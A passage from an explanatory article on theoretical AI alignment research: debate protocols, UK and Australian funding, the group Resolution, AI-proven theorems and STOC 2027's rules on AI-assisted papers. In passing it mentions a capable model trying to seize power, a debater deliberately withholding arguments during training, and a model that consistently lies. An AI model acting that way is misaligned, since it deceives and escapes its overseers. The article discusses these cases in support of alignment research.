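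His more general objection is that trial and error works better for capability than for safety. Suppose poor supervision ruins one in five new models. If the result is a weak model, the company notices that it isn't useful and trains another, but the company may not get a second attempt if the result is a capable model that tries to seize power.

The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Shah and colleagues left risks specific to superintelligence for later work, while Irving's main concern is superintelligence. Shah and colleagues also assume that progress is gradual relative to compute and research effort, not calendar time. They accept that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react to new problems. Developers could still learn from experiments at each step, but only if they stopped to run them.

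The DeepMind plan itself contains an example that favours theory. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because they couldn't safely test it. Someone might want a theoretical argument before building a superintelligent system for the same reason. But the physicists had well-tested equations for the relevant processes, and nobody has comparable equations for what a trained network will do in a new situation.

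Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 461* that today's approach of finding failures and fixing them is roughly adequate, because the industry has learned to monitor its models. But he thinks developers need better methods before AI systems build large parts of their successors, and he welcomed Resolution as an independent group that could raise the alarm.

### Public money and university groups

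The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds outside research. UK AISI argues in the project's agenda that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as experiments. The agenda lists ten open problems about debate protocols alone and describes every existing protocol as insufficient in some way. One problem is to prove that a protocol works even if a debater deliberately withholds its best arguments during training. Another is to restore counterarguments to prover-estimator debate, which dropped them to avoid obfuscated arguments.

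Australia has also paid for work of this kind. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) was a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute and received money from the government's industry department.

Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and recruits doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Aaronson would like the group to serve as a "theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers, because his main difficulty in the field has been finding good problems to work on. The grant supported Jiawei Li's work on the sensitive debate protocol. Aaronson wrote his paper on random networks and the no-coincidence conjecture with John Dunbar, then an undergraduate.

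Universities are also starting to teach the subject. An MIT course in 2026, for example, included a lecture by Greg Gluch on why filters that use little compute can fail. The people who produce such results often come from theory groups rather than AI companies. Sam Gunn, who co-wrote the papers on undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes, was once Aaronson's student.

### Resolution

Resolution is a much larger project, whose founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Irving and others founded it in 2026 under the name Sequent, bringing together members of the UK institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory to study how networks change during training. Resolution's research areas include scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, and each division is to have considerable freedom over its own work.

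Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of how well hiring goes and how much computing power is needed. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. The base grant also includes a small budget for grants to others. Confirmation of the grant came only six weeks after the first conversation.

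The grant is about four times the size of the UK's Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now and also funds Aaronson's group, so a change in the foundation's priorities could affect a large part of the field. Resolution plans to look for other funders once it has shown that its approach works.

One of Resolution's goals is to prove asymptotic guarantees. Such a theorem would show that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, provided that developers use enough data and train for long enough. Resolution intends to prove these theorems under assumptions about the training process, then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove them for real neural networks. Even if the assumptions held, an asymptotic theorem may not give the amount of data and training a developer needs, just as the theorem on filters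 doesn't give the value of ε.

Resolution's founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they may find obstacles instead of solutions, and an independent group can publicise obstacles more freely. Irving hopes to adopt the habit of studying obstacles from complexity theory, where some of the best-known results show why a whole class of methods cannot settle P versus NP. A drawback of independence is that Resolution may need strong security before companies will let it use their best unreleased models. The founders don't claim that any of their research directions is likely to succeed on its own.

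### Letting AI systems do the theory

Resolution expects to make up for the companies' head start by automating much of its research. Irving argues that AI might automate theory sooner than experimental alignment research, because AI systems are better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Writing a formal proof is such a task, and developers can use a proof checker's output as a reward in training. An experiment on a language model gives a less clear answer, since somebody has to decide whether it measured the right thing.

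When the founders made this case, their main example was an AI system's refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The evidence became much stronger in November 2026 with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. That month the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A proof checker certified this proof, and Aaronson reported that human experts had worked through and understood it.

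These successes show that AI systems can prove very hard theorems. They show less about alignment, because mathematicians had already stated both conjectures precisely. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A proof checker can't test whether a definition captures what people care about. Suppose someone defines an honest model as one that never contradicts itself. A model that told the same lie every time would meet that definition, so an AI system might validly prove that some training method always produces honest models even if the method produced consistent liars.

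The UK agenda gives a real example. For some questions no debater can find the right answer, so the agenda aims to prove that a debater is at least honest. That requires a definition of honesty, and the agenda offers only an initial guess. Roughly, a debater counts as honest if no small circuit, even one that can run the debater's own algorithm, is much better than chance at telling the debater's correct runs from its incorrect ones. An honest debater could still make errors, but it would have no practical way to recognise them. People have to judge whether this definition matches what they mean by honesty, because no proof can settle that.

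Some definitions in this field have already contained errors, such as stability in the first paper on prover-estimator debate and the formal no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. Both errors were mathematical, so a machine could in principle have found them. A consistent definition that describes the wrong property is more dangerous, because every correct proof based on it will still pass a machine check.

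Automation can still help with definitions. Irving imagines people proposing ways to model a problem while AI systems derive consequences, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. If a system found the consistent liar counterexample within minutes, researchers could drop the definition the same day. Resolution also plans to test theories against experiments, which would give it a second way to catch false ideas. How much this speeds up alignment depends on how deep the right definitions are. Irving hopes they are fairly shallow, because few people have looked for them, and says it would be very bad news if they required decades of theory-building.

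Resolution expresses doubt about whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are trying to help. Language models make mistakes, and mistakes in research judgement are especially hard to catch.

### The STOC 2027 rules

Theorists already have to deal with many AI-assisted results. Feige (August 2026) observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences, was becoming more common. STOC received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

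These numbers don't show that AI is automating theory faster than other research. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where most papers report experiments, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. Paper counts also don't measure how many papers are correct or important.

The committee's concern is that people can now make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone studies it. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions at a conference whose purpose is partly to let researchers learn from one another. After long debates, the committee adopted several rules as an experiment, which STOC sets out in its call for papers:

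- Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the work.
- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Authors may use AI, but must disclose any substantive use.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

The video is the most direct test of understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let AI help with slides and editing, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it. If they do, they may reject the paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, so STOC could turn away a correct and important theorem that its authors can't explain.

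That outcome makes more sense if other people need to interpret a theorem and build on it than if its only purpose is to establish that something is true. A proof checker can establish that without the authors' help. But a developer who wanted to rely on a theorem about debate or backdoors would have to know what its assumptions mean for a real model, and an author who had never understood them could not help.
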